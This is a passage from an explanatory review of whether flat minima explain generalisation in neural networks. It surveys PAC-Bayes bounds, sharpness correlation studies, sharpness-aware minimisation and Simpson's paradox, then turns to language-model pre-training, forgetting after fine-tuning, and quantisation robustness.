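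The arithmetic task is harder for the volume hypothesis to explain. Networks trained on it show "grokking", in which test accuracy rises suddenly long after the network has fitted the training examples. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but the basin shrank steadily and test accuracy rose sharply. Volume can explain why training found the large basin first, but not why it then moved to a smaller one. These runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step, which may have caused the move. In this case at least, the optimiser's dynamics determined which solution the network finally reached, and that solution was less flat than the earlier one.

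## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Despite the grokking result, most of the theory suggests that flatter minima should generalise better. The experiments are divided.

### Guarantees based on flatness

The main theoretical argument for flat minima is a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern networks with randomly perturbed parameters. Choose a distribution P over the parameters before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards, for instance the trained parameters θ plus Gaussian noise. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

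test error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

Both errors are averages over Q, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P.

If P is a Gaussian centred at zero and both distributions have standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²). More noise therefore tightens the bound, but it also raises the training error unless the minimum is flat. Suppose n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and ‖θ‖² = 100. With σ = 0.1, the last term is 0.22, so the test error exceeds the training error by at most 22 percentage points. With σ = 0.05 the term is 0.45, and with σ = 0.01 it is 2.2, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

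The bound depends on the size of the weights as well as on flatness. A sharp minimum may still generalise well, even though the bound does not guarantee it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, note that almost all existing generalisation bounds are too loose to be informative about current deep networks.

Qiao and colleagues proved a more direct result in 2024 for two-layer ReLU networks with a single input. If GD with a large step size is stable at a minimum, the total change in the slope of the network's function is limited, so the function cannot bend enough to fit random errors in the labels. Liang and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025 to networks with many inputs, where flatness still guarantees generalisation but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The guarantee weakens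 because a flat network can memorise examples with hidden units that are almost never active.

### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed predictors of generalisation. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) with three possible values each. Every run stopped at about the same training loss, so differences in confidence should matter little. Repeat runs and a second data set brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

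They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the gap between training and test error. This correlation is the share of network pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Sharpness measures did best overall. Under the leading one, a network is sharp if a small worst-case perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight, raises its training error substantially. Its correlation was 0.48, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. A measure based on the largest singular values of the layers scored −0.54.

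The next table shows the correlations when only one hyperparameter varies. The last column gives the score of a rule that ignores the trained network and ranks the settings by conventional wisdom, such as "a higher learning rate generalises better".

| Hyperparameter varied | Sharpness | Conventional wisdom |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
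| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |

For learning rate and batch size, the settings that matter most to the flat-minima hypothesis, sharpness predicted generalisation about as well as the setting itself did. A high learning rate might therefore lower sharpness and improve generalisation through separate mechanisms. Jiang and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring how much sharpness helps predict which of two networks generalises better once up to two hyperparameters are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.05, a weak remaining association, compared with 0.16 for the true generalisation gap with a little random error added.

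Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging such correlations, because an average can hide cases in which a measure fails completely. They made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In each test they changed one setting, such as the number of layers from four to five, and checked whether the measure predicted the direction of the change in test error across random seeds. Every measure had at least one test in which it was wrong every time. This standard is hard to meet with so many tests, and some PAC-Bayes measures did well on a large fraction of them. But when the learning rate changed, measures based on the size of the weights outperformed the others, including those based on flatness.

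### Transformers and fine-tuned models

The evidence for a positive correlation came mostly from convolutional networks trained on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the same correlation in larger models, using adaptive sharpness, which is invariant to rescaling. They compared only networks that shared an architecture and training set.

- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% across 56 models. Its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative, depending on whether they normalised the output scores.
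- **CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.** Sharpness did not identify the best of 72 models on ordinary test pictures. On unusual pictures such as sketches, sharper models consistently did better.
- **BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.** The 50 models differed only in their random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

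The learning rate explains the reversal in CLIP. Higher learning rates lowered sharpness, as they usually do, but they also disturbed the features that CLIP had learned from a much larger data set, and those features help with unusual pictures. A model trained from random weights has no such features to lose. In the BERT comparison, all the hyperparameters were the same, so none of them could have created or hidden a correlation.

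Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to CIFAR-10 with 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter networks clearly did better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

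They also showed why no single measure could work everywhere. In a diagonal linear network, one version of average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights of the learned function, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute weight. The first predicts generalisation well when the true function uses few inputs, and the second when it uses all of them about equally. On a sparse task, the two measures could rank the same networks in opposite orders.

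### Changing the sharpness deliberately

Correlations cannot show whether flatness causes generalisation, so some researchers changed the sharpness and measured the effect on test accuracy. One way to do this is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. SAM aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters. Each update moves the parameters uphill by ρ along the batch's gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. When the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, this amounts to a penalty on sharpness that grows with ρ. Away from a minimum, SAM mainly penalises the length of the gradient.

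In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) used SAM and four other interventions. They trained most of their networks on CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached 99%. The learning-rate experiment used batches of 100 and 5,000 examples.

| Change | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batch | Falls | Rises |
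| Higher learning rate, large batch | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size, same ratio | Falls | Stays the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batch | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batch | Falls | Does not rise, and can fall |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation, high learning rate | Stays about the same | Rises |

The interventions produced flatter minima and better accuracy with small batches, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts, but with large batches they made the minima flatter without improving accuracy. There was also no level of sharpness below which accuracy became good, because small-batch networks did much better than large-batch networks with a similar largest eigenvalue.

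The results vary across architectures, and SAM did improve large-batch accuracy in a network with batch normalisation. Kaur and colleagues also caution that their findings need not hold for other measures, such as the trace. The choice of measure matters because full-batch GD's stability limits only the largest eigenvalue, while SGD's also limits how many directions can be steep. A small-batch and a large-batch network with the same largest eigenvalue could therefore have very different total curvature.

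### Norm against sharpness

A higher learning rate may stop improving generalisation because it makes the weights larger as well as the minimum flatter. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports this trade-off in full-batch GD. In each experiment, the runs started from the same weights and differed only in the learning rate. As the edge of stability would predict, the learning rate affected the final sharpness only above 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches from those weights. The sum of the absolute weights also hardly changed at learning rates below 2/s. At higher rates, the sum rose roughly linearly as the sharpness fell. The pattern appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

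PAC-Bayes bounds suggest why flatness could affect generalisation. Their divergence term, ‖θ‖²/(2σ²), shrinks when a flatter minimum allows more noise but grows with the weights, so a higher learning rate can raise or lower it. On 5,000 MNIST images with squared error, test loss was indeed lowest at an intermediate learning rate. On CIFAR-10, this pattern was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared error. The paper also proves that, for a diagonal linear network trained on a single example, neither the flattest solution nor the one with the smallest weights has the lowest expected test error.

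### Flattest solutions that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that whether the flattest minima generalise depends on small details of the architecture. Their two-layer networks received d inputs, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and trained with SAM at a batch size of one, which theory predicts will lower the trace. The experiments used 30 inputs and 100 training examples.

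| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU with bias | No | No |
| ReLU with simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU with simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A hidden unit with a suitable bias (a constant added to its input) can be active for one training example and no other possible input. A network with one such unit per example gives the right answer on the training set and outputs zero everywhere else, so it has learned nothing about the task.

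This network is nevertheless as flat as any that fits the data. With squared error, the trace at zero loss is (2/n) Σ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², where f is the network's output. Wen and colleagues prove that ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is at least 2√(d + 1) for every example, so the trace is at least 22.3 when d = 30. The memorising network attains this bound exactly. A network with four active units, one for each combination of the two relevant inputs, also attains it and is correct on every possible input, so the trace cannot distinguish this perfect solution from the useless memorising one.

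Without biases, each unit's boundary must pass through the origin, so a unit that is active for one example is typically active for half of all possible inputs. This rules out the memorising network. Wen and colleagues prove that any flattest solution then has a test error of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than GD with weight decay, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, which rescales all the hidden activities for an example together, SAM instead found a solution that generalised almost perfectly, even though memorising solutions were still among the flattest. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to this solution, so an improvement from SAM is not in itself evidence that flatness helps. The experiments are small, but they undermine a common argument for the third claim.

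### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Regularisation often improves accuracy while making minima sharper. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) reported an early example in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. When they trained a DenseNet image network on CIFAR-100, larger batches led to larger top eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues had found. But regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than the unregularised one and generalised better.

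In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on three image data sets, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. For each of ten seeds, every version started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The regularised networks were often sharper, including by measures that are invariant to layer rescaling, but they were also more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. Even SAM often increased sharpness when it improved these results.

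Their explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They illustrated this with two classes of points on concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks still classified every training and test point correctly, but their minima became sharper. A narrower gap requires a more precisely placed boundary, whether or not the network has memorised anything. Networks trained on random labels had even sharper minima, by orders of magnitude on one measure.

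Differences in confidence could instead explain the results on image data, as they could for the batch-size experiments. Weight decay and augmentation make a network less likely to become extremely confident on its training images, so a network trained without them could look flat only because it is overconfident.

Han and colleagues studied grokking in 2025 and reached a more favourable conclusion about flatness. As Taleghani and colleagues describe the work, relative flatness and neural collapse (the tendency of each class's features to converge to a single point) both appeared near the onset of generalisation, but only relative flatness consistently predicted it. Training the networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably, while interfering with neural collapse did not.

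This is an intervention, so it gives more direct evidence about causation than a correlation does. But Opazo's objection applies to experiments of this kind, because a penalty based on a proxy for relative flatness can disrupt training in ways unrelated to flatness. The finding also seems to conflict with the grokking runs in which the low-loss basin shrank as test accuracy rose. Both results can be true, since relative flatness concerns a single layer and is corrected for the size of its weights, while basin volume depends on all the parameters and is not corrected in this way.

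### New measures of flatness

Two proposals from 2025 respond to the weak correlations by changing the measure. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use the soft rank of the Hessian,

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues and c is the weight decay coefficient. With c = 0.001, a direction with curvature 1 counts as 0.999, one with curvature 0.001 as 0.5, and one with curvature 0.00001 as 0.01. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions that the data constrain more strongly than weight decay does. Making a steep direction steeper hardly changes it. In the two-parameter example it is about 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), as one would want for networks that compute the same function.

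Shoham and colleagues prove that, for large n, the expected gap between test and training loss is the soft rank divided by n. The proof assumes that the network is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and that its errors are unrelated to how its outputs depend on the parameters. Networks that fit every training label are often overconfident. For them, the gap also depends on a ratio of gradient variance to curvature, which Shoham and colleagues argue is essentially impossible to estimate from the training data.

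Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, instead measure how unevenly a layer's curvature is spread over its directions. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results sum to 1 like probabilities, and take the negative of their Rényi entropy, a measure of evenness. Two directions with curvatures 10 and 10 then count as flatter than two with 19 and 1, although both pairs have a trace of 20. They report that this measure correlates strongly and consistently with generalisation.

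Rényi sharpness does not change when all the curvatures in a layer grow by the same factor, which makes it invariant to layer rescaling. A minimum with curvatures of 1,000 and 1,000 therefore has the same Rényi sharpness as one with curvatures of 10 and 10, even though a learning rate of 0.1 would make GD unstable at the first but not at the second. If Rényi sharpness is what matters for generalisation, the theorems about SGD's preference for a low trace or a low largest eigenvalue do not explain why SGD generalises.

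### How opposed results can both hold

Many of the disagreements come from comparing different sets of networks. Suppose that four networks, with invented figures, differ in their learning rate and in whether training used data augmentation:

| Augmentation | Learning rate | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 20 | 12% |
| No | High | 10 | 10% |
| Yes | Low | 40 | 7% |
| Yes | High | 30 | 5% |

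With or without augmentation, the flatter network has the lower error. But across all four networks, the rank correlation between sharpness and error is −0.33, because augmentation raises sharpness and lowers error. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues showed the same pattern, and Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite the paradox. In their experiments, flatness went with a smaller generalisation gap among unregularised networks but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

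Studies that change only the learning rate or batch size can therefore find that flatter minima generalise better, while studies that change the data, regularisation or architecture find no relation or the reverse. The flat-minima hypothesis is about how SGD chooses among solutions to one training problem, so the relevant comparisons are between models with the same data, regularisation and architecture. Some of these comparisons also don't favour flatter minima, including the large-batch results of Kaur and colleagues and those for the BERT models.

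The theoretical results differ because the flattest solutions compute different functions in different architectures. In the sparse regression task that Li and colleagues analysed, the flattest solution is also the sparsest, and the true function is sparse. In Wen and colleagues' network without biases, low sharpness keeps the weights small enough to prevent memorising. With biases, a network that memorises can be equally flat, so low sharpness no longer guarantees generalisation, although the task, data and loss are unchanged.

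## Does the hypothesis hold for large language models?

The flat-minima hypothesis grew out of work on image classifiers trained for many passes over a small data set. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. Developers usually train with Adam or a variant of it and show the model most of the text only once. They also stop training well above zero loss, which no model could reach because text is partly unpredictable.

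If the model is trained on each text only once, every batch is new, so its training loss is a fair estimate of its test loss. The gap between the two is then almost zero, and flatness can do little to reduce it. Gradient noise could still help by leading training to a region where the loss is lower on all text. Flatness could also affect what happens to the model after pre-training.

### Training on each example once

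In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether small batches help when no training example is repeated. They trained three networks at several batch sizes, once with plentiful data and once with repeated passes over a small part of it.

| Network | Plentiful data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, one pass | 50,000 of the pictures |
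| ConvNeXt-T, an image network | ImageNet, 10 passes with randomly altered pictures | 128,000 pictures |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text, one pass | About 100 million tokens |

With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss, much as Keskar and colleagues had found. When data was plentiful, large batches had the lower loss after any given number of updates, and the only advantage of small batches was that each update needed less computation. In single-pass training, a larger batch changes an update only by making its gradient less noisy, so this comparison isolates the effect of noise.

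Vyas and colleagues also tested whether noisy runs reach different solutions. In one GPT-2 run, they raised the batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 updates. The loss fell sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout. At equal loss, the predictions of a model switched to large batches differed from those of a large-batch model about as much as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random seeds differ from each other. They conclude that SGD follows roughly the same "golden path" as noiseless gradient descent when the data are fresh.

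This is good evidence that gradient noise does not improve the loss in single-pass training, at least for models of this size. Noise could still change sharpness, because the experiments compared only losses and predictions, and two models can match on both while differing greatly in sharpness.

### Equal loss, different models

Earlier work suggests that such hidden differences matter. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models to fill in missing words in artificial text. They knew the true probability of every word, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss.

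At that point the model's probabilities are correct, but individual words remain unpredictable, so the examples' gradients are not zero. The classical identity behind the H/B rule then makes the gradient covariance K equal to the Hessian H. Ordinary text therefore supplies the persistent noise that earlier theorems had to add as label errors. Using the theorem of Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues prove that SGD drifts along the set of minima towards a lower Hessian trace, as if it were minimising a penalty of

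(η/4B) · Tr(H)

The proof covers SGD with a vanishingly small learning rate, started at a minimum of the loss. Real language models do not reach such a minimum, and Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW. In their experiments, the trace still kept falling after the loss had converged, while accuracy on downstream classification tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points on one artificial data set and 4.0 on another.

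They also compared a normally trained model with 235 million parameters to one trained with an extra objective designed to make it adapt badly. Both had a pre-training loss of 3.20. The normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7% on a later task, while the other had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Pre-training loss therefore does not fully determine how useful a model is. The comparison is weak evidence that flatness explains the difference in accuracy, because the extra objective targeted adaptation directly and may have raised the trace as a side effect.

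### How curvature changes during pre-training

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked curvature in more realistic runs. They trained models with the LLaMA-2 architecture, mostly with 93 or 170 million parameters, on educational web text. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were very low at the random starting point and jumped after the first update. They then fell steeply early in training, which is the opposite of progressive sharpening.

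The hypothesis may explain why language models need a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. When Zhou and colleagues shortened warm-up to 16 updates, the loss spiked or stopped falling near the end of warm-up, and higher learning rates produced larger spikes. Over most of the range they tried, doubling the peak learning rate roughly doubled the best warm-up length.

With Adam, however, the Hessian alone does not determine which learning rates are stable. Adam in effect multiplies each parameter's gradient by its own factor. If M is the diagonal matrix of these factors and stays fixed, the stability condition is

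η < 2/λ_max(S), with S = M^(1/2) H M^(1/2)

Suppose one parameter has curvature 100 and factor 0.01, and another has curvature 1 and factor 1. Both contribute 1 to this preconditioned curvature, although their raw curvatures differ a hundredfold. Zhou and colleagues use S in their theory but plot the eigenvalues of H, so their figures show the stability limit only indirectly.

### Wide basins and deep basins

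Later in training, the batch size made a visible difference. Zhou and colleagues trained the larger model for 20,480 updates with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Training with larger batches gave a lower loss, but that loss rose faster when the researchers moved the parameters in a random direction.

They explain this as a trade-off between depth and flatness. In their model, the long-run probability of being in a basin is proportional to exp(−F/τ), where

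F = L + (τ/2) ln det H

Here L and H are the loss and Hessian at the bottom of the basin, and the temperature τ is proportional to η/B. Suppose one basin is deeper, with a loss lower by 0.01, and the other has a tenth of its curvature in ten directions. At τ = 0.002, the flatter basin is about 670 times as probable. With a batch four times as large, τ is 0.0005 and the deeper basin is about 4,900 times as probable.

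This is the Occam factor of Bayesian inference at a different temperature. Like the earlier escape theories, it assumes separate basins and enough time for the optimiser to move between them. It also fits Adam poorly. The derivation requires an optimiser that divides each gradient by a quantity proportional to its noise variance, but Adam divides by roughly the standard deviation when noise dominates.

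The experiments also do not clearly show that batch size determines which basin the model ends up in. When Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size at different times, all the runs eventually joined the same loss curve, a result they acknowledge their theory cannot fully explain. If small batches had led the model into a different basin, the timing would probably have mattered. The result looks more like the golden path, on which noise keeps the loss higher until a larger batch removes the noise. The difference in width could also be due to the amount of training text, because after equal numbers of updates the run with the largest batches had trained on 16 times as much text as the run with the smallest.

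The role of η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, has better support. Three ways of reducing this ratio by a factor of 16 led to nearly identical loss curves: multiplying the batch size by 16, dividing the learning rate by 16, or multiplying the batch size by 4 and dividing the learning rate by 4. Dividing only the learning rate by 4, which reduces the ratio by a factor of 4, led to a different curve.

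### Adam's memory and batch noise

Adam has two further settings that may affect flatness, the decay factors β₁ and β₂. The first controls the average of past gradients that sets the direction of each update, and the second controls the average of past squared gradients, whose square root Adam divides by. With the common defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, these averages mainly reflect about the last 10 and 1,000 updates, respectively. Developers of large language models often lower β₂ to 0.95.

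*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) derives how these memories change the average path of training. It measures sharpness by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which to first order is proportional to the largest rise in loss inside a small box around the parameters.

Without noise, Adam's correction to the path contains this measure with the coefficient

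β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

A positive coefficient penalises sharpness and a negative one rewards it. The second term is negative because the divisor is based on past gradients. If the gradient has been growing, the divisor is too small and the step is longer than it would otherwise be, and if the gradient has been shrinking, the step is shorter. Adam therefore moves faster towards steep regions than towards flat ones.

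To describe the effect of noise, let R be the variance of the batch gradient divided by the squared length of the full gradient. For β₂ close to 1, their formulas reduce to approximately

(1 − R) · β₁/(1 − β₁) − (1 − 2R) · β₂/(1 − β₂)

With β₁ = 0.9, this gives:

| R | Coefficient for β₂ = 0.95 | Coefficient for β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full batch) | −10 | −990 |
| 0.25 | −3 | −493 |
| 1 | 19 | 999 |

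A longer memory in the divisor thus favours flatness when batches are small and opposes it when they are large, with the effect reversing near R = 0.5. If R is 1 at a batch size of 1,000, for example, the effect reverses at a batch size of about 2,000.

The derivation assumes that the noise is small, but it is not small at the reversal. When β₂ is close to 1, the divisor averages over so many batches that it is nearly constant, and one can calculate the same terms without assuming small noise. The factors 1 − R and 1 − 2R then become 1/(1 + R) and 1/(1 + R)², which are never negative. At R = 1 and β₂ = 0.999, the coefficient is about −245 instead of 999. By this calculation, noise weakens Adam's bias towards sharpness, but raising β₂ still strengthens it. Cattaneo and Shigida say that their approximation may be inaccurate for very small batches, and they predict only the direction of effects.

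Their experiments support the reversal better than the derivation does. They trained a 55-million-parameter transformer on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. Raising β₂ mostly improved the best validation result with small batches and mostly made it worse with large ones. They also trained a 280-million-parameter model of the Llama 3 design on 25 billion tokens without repeating any. Changing β₂ again had opposite effects for batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences, here on sharpness at the end of training. Optimiser settings can therefore affect sharpness in single-pass training too, but noise does not favour flatness at every setting of Adam.

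### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Developers usually change a language model after pre-training. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower task, and quantisation stores its weights with fewer bits. If either change moves the parameters by Δ and the gradient is small, the pre-training loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. Flatness keeps this rise small, a benefit that does not depend on any theory of generalisation. The relevant measure of flatness is the curvature along Δ, not the largest eigenvalue or the trace of H.

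*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training makes a model's parameters more fragile and can leave the model worse after fine-tuning than if pre-training had stopped earlier. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prevent this by pre-training towards flatter regions. They compared AdamW with SAM, which is designed to lower sharpness, on models with 20 to 150 million parameters.

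They pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on computer code. When the two models had equal loss on the code, the pre-training loss had risen by about 0.5 for the model trained with AdamW and 0.1 for the one trained with SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting between models with equal loss before fine-tuning, so it was not simply acting like shorter training.

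Ordinary learning-rate settings had a similar effect. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay phase both reduced forgetting, even when they made the original model worse. Decaying over 20% of training gave the best original model, but decaying over 5% gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one.

In a larger test, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more. The version trained with SAM scored slightly lower on a set of standard benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2) but usually lost less performance after later changes.

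| Later change | Reduction in lost benchmark performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | No improvement |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 40% |

They also measured curvature along the fine-tuning path in the 60-million-parameter models. Both SAM and higher learning rates lowered it, which supports flatness as the explanation. But the quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, and its error grew with more pre-training. Since SAM's advantage was also largest after long pre-training, curvature at the starting point explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

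### Loss of accuracy under quantisation

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of saved copies of open language models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage from quantisation stayed fairly steady over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell at the end of training.

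Earlier studies had attributed the damage to the amount of training data. To separate the effect of data from that of learning rate decay, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The damage after each decay was about the same. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace also rose abruptly whenever the learning rate fell, as expected if the learning rate limits sharpness at the edge of stability. The early flattening that Zhou and colleagues observed therefore need not last until the end of training.

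Higher learning rates led to flatter models whose loss rose less under quantisation, even when their loss before quantisation was similar. Quantisation moved the parameters of these models further, so their advantage must come from the shape of the loss and not from smaller rounding errors. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate also helped. At 3 bits, the averaged model had a lower loss than any of the models trained with a decaying learning rate, although its loss was higher than theirs at full precision.

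Raw sharpness is still an imperfect guide to this kind of damage. Quantisation methods usually store a scale for each small group of weights, so rounding errors grow with the size of the weights. In the two-parameter example, if a and b have separate scales, a 5% error in each has the same effect at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), even though the first point is fifty times sharper. But a fine-tuning update that moves b by 0.05 changes the output ten times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). A measure of flatness that predicts forgetting may therefore fail to predict the damage from quantisation.
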